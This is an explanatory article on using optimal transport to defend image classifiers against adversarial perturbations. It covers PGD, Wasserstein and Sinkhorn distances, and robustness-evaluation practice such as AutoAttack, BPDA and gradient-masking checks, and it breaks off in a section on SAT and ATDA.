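# Optimal transport as a defence against adversarial attacks

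## What adversarial attacks do and what optimal transport measures

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Object detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness. Work on defences goes back to about 2014, and one family of defences uses tools from optimal transport, a much older branch of mathematics.

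Optimal transport began in the eighteenth century with Gaspard Monge's problem of how to move earth from where it lies to where a builder needs it with the least total effort. In the twentieth century, Leonid Kantorovich reformulated the problem for economic planning in a way that a computer can solve. Machine learning mostly uses the theory to measure how much two collections of points, or two probability distributions, differ, based on the least effort needed to turn one into the other. An adversarial attack moves the vectors that a network computes from its inputs. Optimal transport measures that movement, and a defender can try to train or build the network to keep it small.

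### Adversarial examples, norms and representations

The altered input, called the adversarial example, is x + δ, where x is the original input, with correct label y, and δ is the change, or perturbation. The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise anyone could fool a classifier by swapping the picture for another one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into uniform grey.

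The limit consists of a norm, which measures the size of δ, and the perturbation size ε, which is the largest norm the attacker may reach. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 limit lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

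Papers on images usually give ε in brightness levels out of 255, so "ε = 8" in L∞ means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), and if all of them change by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. A limit of 8 in L2 would mean something quite different, so ε can't be interpreted without its norm and scale.

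A change of 3% per pixel can overturn a network's decision because the effects of many small changes can add up. A network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the previous vector of numbers into a new one. Such a vector is a representation of the input, and may come from a hidden layer or from the outputs just before the final probabilities, called logits. Take a single unit that adds up 3,072 pixel values with weights of size 0.02, some positive and some negative. If the attacker moves each pixel by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by about 1.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but this example illustrates how small changes can accumulate. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) describe adversarial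 examples as small perturbations that produce a large shift in the model's representations. Their defence is meant to reduce that shift.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find a damaging δ, an attacker turns the machinery of training around. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on the input x with label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attacker who knows the network raises it by adjusting x instead, using the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction that makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method does this in one jump, x + ε·sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature, takes many smaller steps:

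$$\hat{x}_0 = x + \eta, \qquad \hat{x}_{n+1} = \Pi\big(\hat{x}_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_n} L(\theta, \hat{x}_n, y))\big)$$

Here η is a random starting shift within the limit, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings any result outside the limit back to the nearest allowed image. In L∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel with original value 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. It stays at 108 unless the gradient changes sign. A second clip keeps all values within the valid range of an image.

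PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out rare, isolated maxima with higher losses.

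Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the worst allowed change to each input. The trainer then chooses parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, updates the parameters on the resulting adversarial examples, and moves to the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions don't hold here, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case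 loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

In these results, adversarial training improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, a wide network's accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at ε = 8, using seven PGD steps of size 2. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly when the attacker took one gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack as well as the network. It also depends on the attack used in training. Networks trained only on one-step examples with a large ε overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

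Min-max training aims for the right label on each perturbed input, one input at a time. Its formula doesn't refer to representations or to any image other than the one under attack. Optimal transport can be used to compare whole batches.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

Suppose a network reduces each image to a single number. Two clean images map to 0 and 2, and an attack moves the first to 1.9 and the second to 0.1. How far has the attack moved the batch?

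The answer requires a cost for moving one unit of mass from one place to another, usually the squared distance. Moving 0 to 1.9, or 2 to 0.1, costs 3.61 per unit, while moving 0 to 0.1, or 2 to 1.9, costs 0.01. A transport plan is a table whose entry P<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of mass that goes from clean point i to attacked point j. Each row must add up to the mass that leaves the clean point, and each column to the mass that arrives at the attacked one. Here there are two points on each side, each with half of the total mass, so these rules leave one free choice, the share w of the mass that travels from an image to its own attacked version. The average cost is then 0.01 + 3.6w.

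Pairing every image with its own attacked version (w = 1) costs 3.61. The cheapest plan has w = 0, sends 0 to 0.1 and 2 to 1.9, and costs 0.01. Optimal transport always reports the cheapest plan. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the square root of that minimum cost,

$$W_2(\mu, \nu) = \Big( \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \, \|x_i - y_j\|^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

where μ and ν are the two distributions, with points x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>j</sub>. In the example it is 0.1. Each image has moved by 1.9 and the distance between the two batches is 0.1, because the two images have all but exchanged places. If they belong to different classes, the attack has succeeded completely, and the distance hardly registers it. The example is an extreme case, and a defence that also penalises wrong labels would notice the exchange. Still, a transport distance between batches measures how far the *collection* has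 moved, which can be much less than how far its members have.

Despite this weakness, transport distances have an advantage over more familiar ways of comparing distributions. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, compares two distributions that each consist of a single point. Their total variation distance, which compares the mass that the two distributions assign to each region, equals 2 whenever the points differ, however close they are. Their Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points. Two batches of representations almost never share a point, so measures based on overlap or density ratios are at or near their maximum. Such measures then provide no useful gradient for learning, as Zhang and Wang (2019) note in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. A transport distance decreases smoothly as the batches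 approach each other, so a training procedure can use its gradient to reduce it.

### Transport maps and Brenier's theorem

Monge's original version of the problem is stricter than Kantorovich's because it requires a transport map, a function T that sends each point of the first distribution to a single destination, so it cannot split the mass at a point. If the first distribution has all its mass at one point and the second has mass at two, no map turns the first into the second, but a plan can divide the mass between the two points. For two batches with the same number of equally weighted points, both versions have the same minimum, because at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing.

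On a line, the best pairing matches the two sets in sorted order. For two clean points x < x′ and two targets y < y′, the total squared distance is larger for the crossed pairing (x with y′, x′ with y) than for the ordered one. The difference is 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y), which is always positive. For the features in the example, it is 2 × 2 × 1.8 = 7.2 over two pairs, or 3.6 per unit of mass, as before.

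Brenier's theorem extends this ordering to any number of dimensions. Suppose that the first distribution has a density (so no single point carries mass), that both distributions have finite second moments, and that the cost is squared distance. Then there is exactly one optimal transport map, apart from differences on sets of zero mass, and it has the form T = ∇φ, where φ is a convex function. In one dimension the gradient is the ordinary derivative, and the derivative of a convex function never decreases, which recovers the sorted matching. The sorted matching in the example follows the line T(x) = 0.1 + 0.9x, the derivative of the convex function 0.1x + 0.45x². The attack follows T(x) = 1.9 − 0.9x, which slopes downwards and so is not the derivative of any convex function.

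Batches of data are finite sets of points and have no density, but part of the theorem still holds for them. In an optimal plan, reassigning destinations among any number of points cannot lower the total cost, a property called cyclical monotonicity. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) treat an attack as a transport map and use this property to judge whether its cost is higher than necessary. They measure the excess with the Monge gap, which is the map's cost minus the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the same end points. In the example, the gap is 3.61 − 0.01 = 3.60.

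Brenier's theorem does not guarantee that the optimal map is smooth. For example, |x| is convex, but its derivative jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a map equal to that derivative sends two inputs on either side of zero to points 2 apart, however close the inputs are. A defender who wants small input changes to cause only small representation changes must separately bound how steep the map can get.

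### Smoothing and the Sinkhorn algorithm

Finding the cheapest plan exactly is expensive inside a training loop. The Hungarian algorithm, a classical exact method for pairing n points with n others, needs on the order of n³ operations, and training would have to repeat the calculation for every batch. The optimal plan can also switch abruptly when the points move a little. Entropic smoothing deals with both problems by adding a charge for concentrated plans:

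$$W_\sigma(\mu, \nu) = \min_{P} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} + \sigma \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

C<sub>ij</sub> is the cost of moving a unit of mass from point i to point j, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the masses at the two points. By convention, W<sub>σ</sub> has no square root, so it should be compared with the squared Wasserstein distance. The second term is zero when every clean point spreads its mass over all the attacked points in proportion to their weights, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. The entropy parameter σ sets how much this term counts relative to the transport cost. As σ approaches zero, the solution approaches a plan with the lowest transport cost, and as σ grows, it approaches the fully spread plan.

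With this term the problem has exactly one solution, and the solution has a simple form. Setting the derivative with respect to each P<sub>ij</sub> to zero, with one multiplier for each row and column constraint, gives P<sub>ij</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>K<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where K<sub>ij</sub> = exp(−C<sub>ij</sub>/σ). Only the row factors u and the column factors v remain unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by correcting rows and columns in turn:

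1. Compute K from the costs, and set every v<sub>j</sub> to 1.
2. Set u<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> K<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>. Every row of the plan now has the right sum, though the columns may not.
3. Set v<sub>j</sub> = b<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> K<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>i</sub>. Now the columns are right, and the rows may be slightly off again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are correct within a chosen tolerance.

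One round takes on the order of n² operations for n points on each side. These are matrix-vector products, which run very fast on graphics processors. A small σ keeps the plan close to the exact one but makes the algorithm converge more slowly, as Peyré shows.

Take the four features again with σ = 1. The entries of K are e<sup>−3.61</sup> ≈ 0.027 for an image and its own attacked version, and e<sup>−0.01</sup> ≈ 0.990 for the crossed pairs. Each row adds up to 1.017, so step 2 gives both row factors the value 0.5/1.017 ≈ 0.492. The columns then add up to 0.5 already, and the algorithm stops after one round. (This is a gift of the example's symmetry. Real batches need many rounds.) Each own-version pair receives 0.0133 of the mass and each crossed pair 0.4867. In general the own-version pairs together receive a share of

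$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{3.6/\sigma}}$$

which is about 2.7% at σ = 1 and about 41% at σ = 10. Only the ratio of the cost gap to σ matters. If a network doubled all its features, the gap would grow from 3.6 to 14.4, and σ would have to quadruple to give the same plan. A value of σ from one network therefore means little for another whose representations have a different scale.

### The Sinkhorn divergence

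With smoothing, the transport cost W<sub>σ</sub> between a distribution and itself is no longer zero, because the penalty on concentrated plans favours spreading mass even when nothing needs to move. For the clean features 0 and 2, it is 0.675 at σ = 1. With heavy smoothing and squared distance, the distribution that minimises W<sub>σ</sub> to a given target has all its mass at the target's mean, so training on W<sub>σ</sub> would squeeze the representations together instead of matching them.

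The Sinkhorn divergence removes the bias by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself:

$$S_\sigma(\mu, \nu) = W_\sigma(\mu, \nu) - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\sigma(\mu, \mu) - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\sigma(\nu, \nu)$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and, for squared distance, positive otherwise. Bouniot and colleagues use it in their training loss. In the example at σ = 1, the cross term is 0.676 and the two self-terms are 0.675 and 0.655, which leaves a divergence of 0.011, close to the exact minimum of 0.01. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of smoothing.

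| Smoothing | Mass on own-version pairs | Average cost of the plan | Smoothed cost W<sub>σ</sub> | Sinkhorn divergence S<sub>σ</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| σ = 1 | 2.7% | 0.11 | 0.676 | 0.011 |
| σ = 10 | 41% | 1.49 | 1.649 | 0.0035 |
| σ → ∞ | 50% | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0 |

In this example, heavy smoothing doesn't solve the exchange problem and makes the divergence less sensitive to what the attack did. More smoothing makes the plan connect more of each image to its own attacked version (second column), but the self-terms grow along with the cross term and cancel it (last column). In the limit of large σ, with squared distance, the divergence is the squared distance between the two means, which is 0 here because both means equal 1. A penalty that compares each image directly with its own attacked version would be 3.61. Logit pairing, an earlier defence that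 Zhang and Wang discuss, makes this kind of comparison on the logits.

### Where a defence can use transport

Optimal transport can be used in the training loss. Bouniot and colleagues add a transport distance between the clean and attacked representations of a batch, so that the network learns to keep the two close. Optimal transport can also shape the attacks a model trains on. Zhang and Wang perturb a whole batch to push its features as far as possible, in transport distance, from the clean ones. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues let the adversary choose any data distribution, with a penalty on its squared Wasserstein distance from the training data.

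A designer can also build the network's map from input to representation as an approximate transport map and limit how much it can stretch the distance between neighbouring inputs. Another use of transport is purification, which moves a suspect image back towards the distribution of clean images before the classifier receives it.

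## Setting the threat model and the tests before training

Wherever a defence uses transport, its builder claims that the model keeps a certain accuracy under attack, and needs to state which attacks the claim covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this statement the threat model and point out that without one, nobody can design an experiment that would fairly refute the claim. The builder should set the threat model before training, because the training attack needs a norm and an ε, and because someone who picks the test afterwards can pick one that the model happens to pass.

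### What the attacker may do and know

The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Any wrong label is usually easier to get, so robustness against that goal is the stronger claim. The norm and ε limit how much the attacker can change the input. A model trained only on L∞ examples has limited robustness in other norms, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Norm limits match real attackers rather poorly, but Carlini and colleagues defend them as a minimum because a model that can't resist small L∞ changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, even though a model that resists them may fail too.

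Three levels of attacker knowledge recur in this literature:

- **Nothing about the internals.** The attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer.
- **The classifier only.** The attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that a protective step, such as a purifier, stands in front of it.
- **The whole system.** The attacker knows every component and its parameters, though not the random numbers that the system will draw. An attack designed with this knowledge is an adaptive attack.

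Researchers disagree about the middle level. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that it comes closest to practice, because many deployed systems use classifiers with public weights. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The choice can greatly affect the result. In the *FlowPure* experiments, DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, averaged 89.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew only the classifier and 40.6% against one who knew everything. The higher figure holds only while the purifier stays secret, so it can supplement a whole-system test but can't replace one. A defence that changes only the training has no middle level, since anyone who has the classifier has the defence.

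The threat model should also include the number of tries the attacker gets. Limiting the attacker's computation makes little sense if the attacker has the weights, because most real attackers who can run 100 gradient steps can also run 1,000. A more realistic limit is the number of times an attacker can submit an input to the live system, and this limit matters a great deal if the defence is random.

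### Why a few steps of PGD are a weak test

Bouniot and colleagues trained their defence, Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT), on seven-step PGD examples and tested it with ten-step PGD. This test is nearly the same as the training attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such a test is likely to overestimate robustness, because a model can overfit to the attack used in training. Bouniot and colleagues also ran a trust-region attack, which takes up to 2,000 steps to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

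*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

Cross-entropy can fail numerically when PGD uses it as its loss. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's logits by 100. The predicted labels stay the same, but a gap of 5 between the correct logit and the next highest becomes 500. The probabilities of the wrong classes then round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a milder, natural case in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient vanished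 at almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three logits are 100 times larger. It becomes positive when the model's answer is wrong.

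Croce and Hein also automated the step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations, the first after 22% of the total. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best with cross-entropy, and 48.5% under APGD with the DLR loss.

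### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that the person running the test has nothing to tune:

- APGD with cross-entropy looks for any wrong label.
- Targeted APGD with a version of the DLR loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the largest loss within ε.
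- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because they fail on different models and images. A CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 79.3%, which FAB did not reduce at all. APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 40.0%, targeted APGD to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four combined to 18.5%. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

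Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, including Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering defence, whose robust accuracy fell from 60.6% to 36.6%. AutoAttack is still commonly used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models.

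However, implementations of the same attack can differ in quality. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks under equal budgets. They plotted accuracy against ε for each attack and scored it by how close its curve came to the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each ε. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A builder who uses the weaker version could unknowingly overstate a defence's robustness.

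Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. It applies standard attacks using the system's gradient, so it suits a defence like SAT, whose trained network is an ordinary differentiable classifier. Many other defences need attacks designed specifically against them. Leaderboards have tended to avoid this problem by excluding defences with random or non-differentiable parts, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

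### Parts without a usable gradient

Suppose that a defence first cleans an image with a function g and then classifies g(x) with a network f. If g rounds pixel values, for instance, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD through the whole system gets nowhere. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real g on the way forward and substitutes a differentiable approximation on the way back. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest substitute is the identity function:

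$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned image. The gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real cleaning function g, because the attack became much weaker or failed completely when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes.

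BPDA can be too weak a test. In the *FlowPure* experiments, it left DiffPure with 71.7% accuracy, while a stronger attack left it with 40.6%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that evaluators of diffusion purifiers long treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack because exact gradients through many denoising steps take so much computation. Evaluators should use the exact gradient where one exists, even though it takes more computation.

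OTAD, a defence that Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) built on transport maps, shows why an evaluator has to examine each component. It finds the training images nearest to the input, solves an optimisation problem to compute a representation that fits a smooth map through those neighbours, and passes the representation to a classifier. The neighbour search has no useful gradient, since a small change to the input either leaves the neighbours unchanged or abruptly replaces one. The solution to the optimisation problem has no simple formula to differentiate. An evaluator who ran PGD on the underlying network and fed the results to OTAD would only be running a transfer attack.

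A fuller test would attack the neighbour search directly, by pushing the input towards training images of another class. If one component's failure is enough to break the defence, the defence is no more robust than that component. The test would also need a differentiable approximation of the solver, and the neural network that Gai and colleagues train to imitate the solver for speed looks like a natural candidate.

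Testing a defence's components separately also shows where its robustness comes from. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the protective components and attacking what remains. If the stripped model still looks robust, something in it is probably making the attack fail. For SAT, the control is the same network trained with the same attack but without the Sinkhorn term. This control is needed to tell whether a good score comes entirely from the adversarial training.

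### Random defences and repeated submissions

Some defences add random noise or pick a random transformation for each input, so the gradient differs from one draw to the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). AutoAttack's procedure for random models averages 20 gradients per step. Evaluators can check whether an attack has converged by adding more steps or draws. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on purification, reports that doing so did not make its EOT attack more successful.

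Averaging gradients over draws can mislead an attack, though. Suppose one change to an image fools the classifier on half of the draws, and the opposite change fools it on the other half. The two gradients cancel, and the attack stays near the original image, where it fools neither half. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove in *DiffHammer* that averaging can do worse than attacking one group of draws alone if the groups' weak points lie far enough apart. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those draws more weight.

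An attacker who needs only one success can also submit the same image repeatedly. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each independent draw, it withstands N submissions with probability p<sup>N</sup>, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). At p = 0.9, the probability of withstanding ten submissions is 35%. Average accuracy does not measure this risk. A defence that always classifies half of the attacked images correctly and always misclassifies the rest has the same 50% average as one that classifies every image correctly half of the time. After ten submissions of each image, the first still withstands the attack on half of the images, while the second does so on only about 0.1%.

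Wang and colleagues therefore report two scores. Let A<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if submission i of image j fools the system and 0 otherwise, for S images and N submissions each:

$$\text{average} = 1 - \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \max_i A_{ij}$$

If the threat model allows M submissions, the test needs at least M trials per image. If p is the probability that the defence classifies an image correctly in one trial, the probability that it does so in all M submissions is p<sup>M</sup>. The expected value of any score from N trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, so it can't equal p<sup>M</sup> for every p when N is less than M. With too few trials, the usual estimate is too optimistic. The evaluator should run the same number of trials on clean images, because random defences also make random mistakes on those. DiffPure classified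 91.0% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly on average, but only 76.6% correctly in all ten submissions.

Fixing the random seed removes the resubmission problem and makes the system much easier to test. Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed in three random defences, and two kept almost the same robustness. The third, DiffPure, fell from 88% to 67% under AutoAttack's APGD, but alternating between three noise patterns restored the full score. Most of the apparent protection therefore seems to come from the denoising, though both figures depend on an attack that later work has surpassed.

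### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence looks strong only because its gradients mislead the attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six completely and the seventh partially. They list five warning signs, none of which can appear when an attack works properly. The numbers in the last column are invented examples of robust accuracy on a ten-class dataset.

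| Sign | Why it points to a faulty attack | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has more chances to raise the loss | 45% after one step, 52% after 20 |
| An attack without the weights beats one that has them | Knowing the weights can't hurt the attacker | 38% under Square Attack, 50% under APGD |
| Accuracy stays up at an enormous ε | The attacker could turn every image grey | 30% at ε = 128 in L∞ |
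| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Gradients should find them more easily | Noise fools images that PGD left correct |
| A larger ε doesn't reduce accuracy | Every smaller change is still allowed | 47% at ε = 8, 49% at ε = 16 |

Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive than comparing their average scores, since two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images. A large gap between cross-entropy and DLR results is also a useful clue.

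A results table with no warning signs doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, and ordinary adversarial training needs checking too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. Anyone who tunes SAT's settings should repeat the checks on the final model.

### The area under the accuracy curve

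Robust accuracy at one perturbation size ε can hide differences at other sizes. Bouniot and colleagues compared two versions of SAT on CIFAR-100, with entropy parameters σ of 1 and 100. The version with σ = 100 was more accurate at ε = 2 (47.1% to 42.5%), but the version with σ = 1 was more accurate at ε = 8 (28.8% to 24.0%). The curves cross at about ε = 5, so either version could look better in a paper that tested only one size.

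Bouniot and colleagues propose the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC), which is the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a chosen limit:

$$\mathrm{AUAC}_{\varepsilon_{max}}(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, \varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

In their code repository, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch give an example with accuracies of 96, 64.95, 34.52, 16.73, 7.81 and 3.73% at ε = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the two end values count half:

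$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{96 + 3.73}{2} + 64.95 + 34.52 + 16.73 + 7.81\right) = \frac{173.875}{5} \approx 34.8\%$$

A plain average of the six accuracies would give 37.3%, so anyone who compares AUACs needs to know the rule and the spacing.

In the example, the stretch from ε = 0 to 1 contributes 16.1 of the 34.8 points, mostly because the model is so accurate on clean images. Cinà and colleagues object that areas under such curves depend on clean accuracy, so they don't allow a fair comparison between models whose clean accuracy differs.

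The upper limit on perturbation size can also change which setting scores higher. Bouniot and colleagues use two limits: 16, beyond which they consider the change visible, and 30, beyond which they think people can no longer recognise the class. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, σ = 10 scores 44.7% and σ = 1 scores 44.3% when the limit is 16, but σ = 10 falls behind, at 28.1% to 29.7%, when the limit is 30. Nearly half of the longer range is above 16, which they regard as outside the scope of adversarial examples.

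AUAC also fits the threat model poorly. It gives every perturbation size equal weight, but an attacker who may go up to ε = 8 has no reason to stop at 2. The measure makes more sense if the defender doesn't know how large the perturbations will be, which is the case Bouniot and colleagues have in mind. Even then, the curve is more informative than its average, and a weak attack inflates both.

### A short test protocol

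1. Before training, write down the norm, ε and its scale, the attacker's goal, and the number of submissions M. Assume that the attacker knows the whole system.
2. Train a control model with the same network and training attack but without the transport component.
3. Run AutoAttack from its original code on both models, and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.
4. Double the number of steps and add random starts until the accuracy stops falling.
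5. If the system has parts without a usable gradient, write an adaptive attack on the whole system, with exact gradients where they exist and BPDA elsewhere. Then attack each component separately.
6. If the system is random, first check that the attack works with a fixed seed. Then average gradients over draws, try an attack that targets shared weaknesses, and submit each image at least M times.
7. Check for the five signs of gradient masking. If one appears, repair the attack before reporting a score.
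8. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the stated ε and the whole accuracy curve. If AUAC is included, give its upper limit, spacing and integration rule. Release the code and the trained weights so that others can try to break the defence.

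## Training a classifier to keep clean and attacked representations close

Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT) changes only a network's training loss, not its architecture. The idea comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier work on data that differ from its training data, such as night-time photographs for a model trained on daylight ones. A common method is to train the network until its representations of the two sets have similar distributions, so that a classifier that works on one set should also work on the other. SAT treats clean images as one domain and attacked images as the other.

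*Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied this analogy to a weakness of training on one-step attacks. These attacks need little enough computation for large-scale training, but their examples always lie on the boundary of the allowed region, so a network can learn to resist only those few points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, a network trained on one-step examples had 88.8% robust accuracy against the one-step attack and 7.4% against PGD. Song and colleagues hoped that a network with matching clean and attacked representations would generalise better to attacks not used in training.

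The analogy with domain adaptation is imperfect because the defender has more information. In ordinary domain adaptation, the night-time photographs often have no labels, and nobody knows which daylight photograph corresponds to which night-time one, so matching the two distributions is sensible. A defender who generates the attacked images knows the label and original of each one, but a loss that compares only distributions uses neither.

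### Matching means and covariances

Song and colleagues called their method Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation (ATDA). It adds two alignment terms to the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\|m - \hat m\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{k^2}\,\|C - \hat C\|_1$$

Here k is the number of classes, m and m̂ are the average logits of the clean and attacked images, and C and Ĉ are their covariance matrices. Song and colleagues call the first term maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but it compares only the means of the logits. A full MMD compares distributions through a kernel and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only if they are equal. The second term is a form of correlation alignment (CORAL).

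Two different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose four clean images, each with a single feature, have values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and their attacked copies have values −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so both ATDA terms are zero. The optimal transport plan still moves the points by a mean squared distance of about 0.59, because two of the four have to move by a full unit.

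ATDA also has a margin loss that uses labels. Song and colleagues added it because even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee that clean and attacked images of the same class end up near each other. The loss keeps a running centre for each class and penalises an image whose logits are closer to another class's centre than to its own class's. In the ablation experiments, the mean and covariance terms brought most of the improvement, while the margin loss helped less consistently across datasets.

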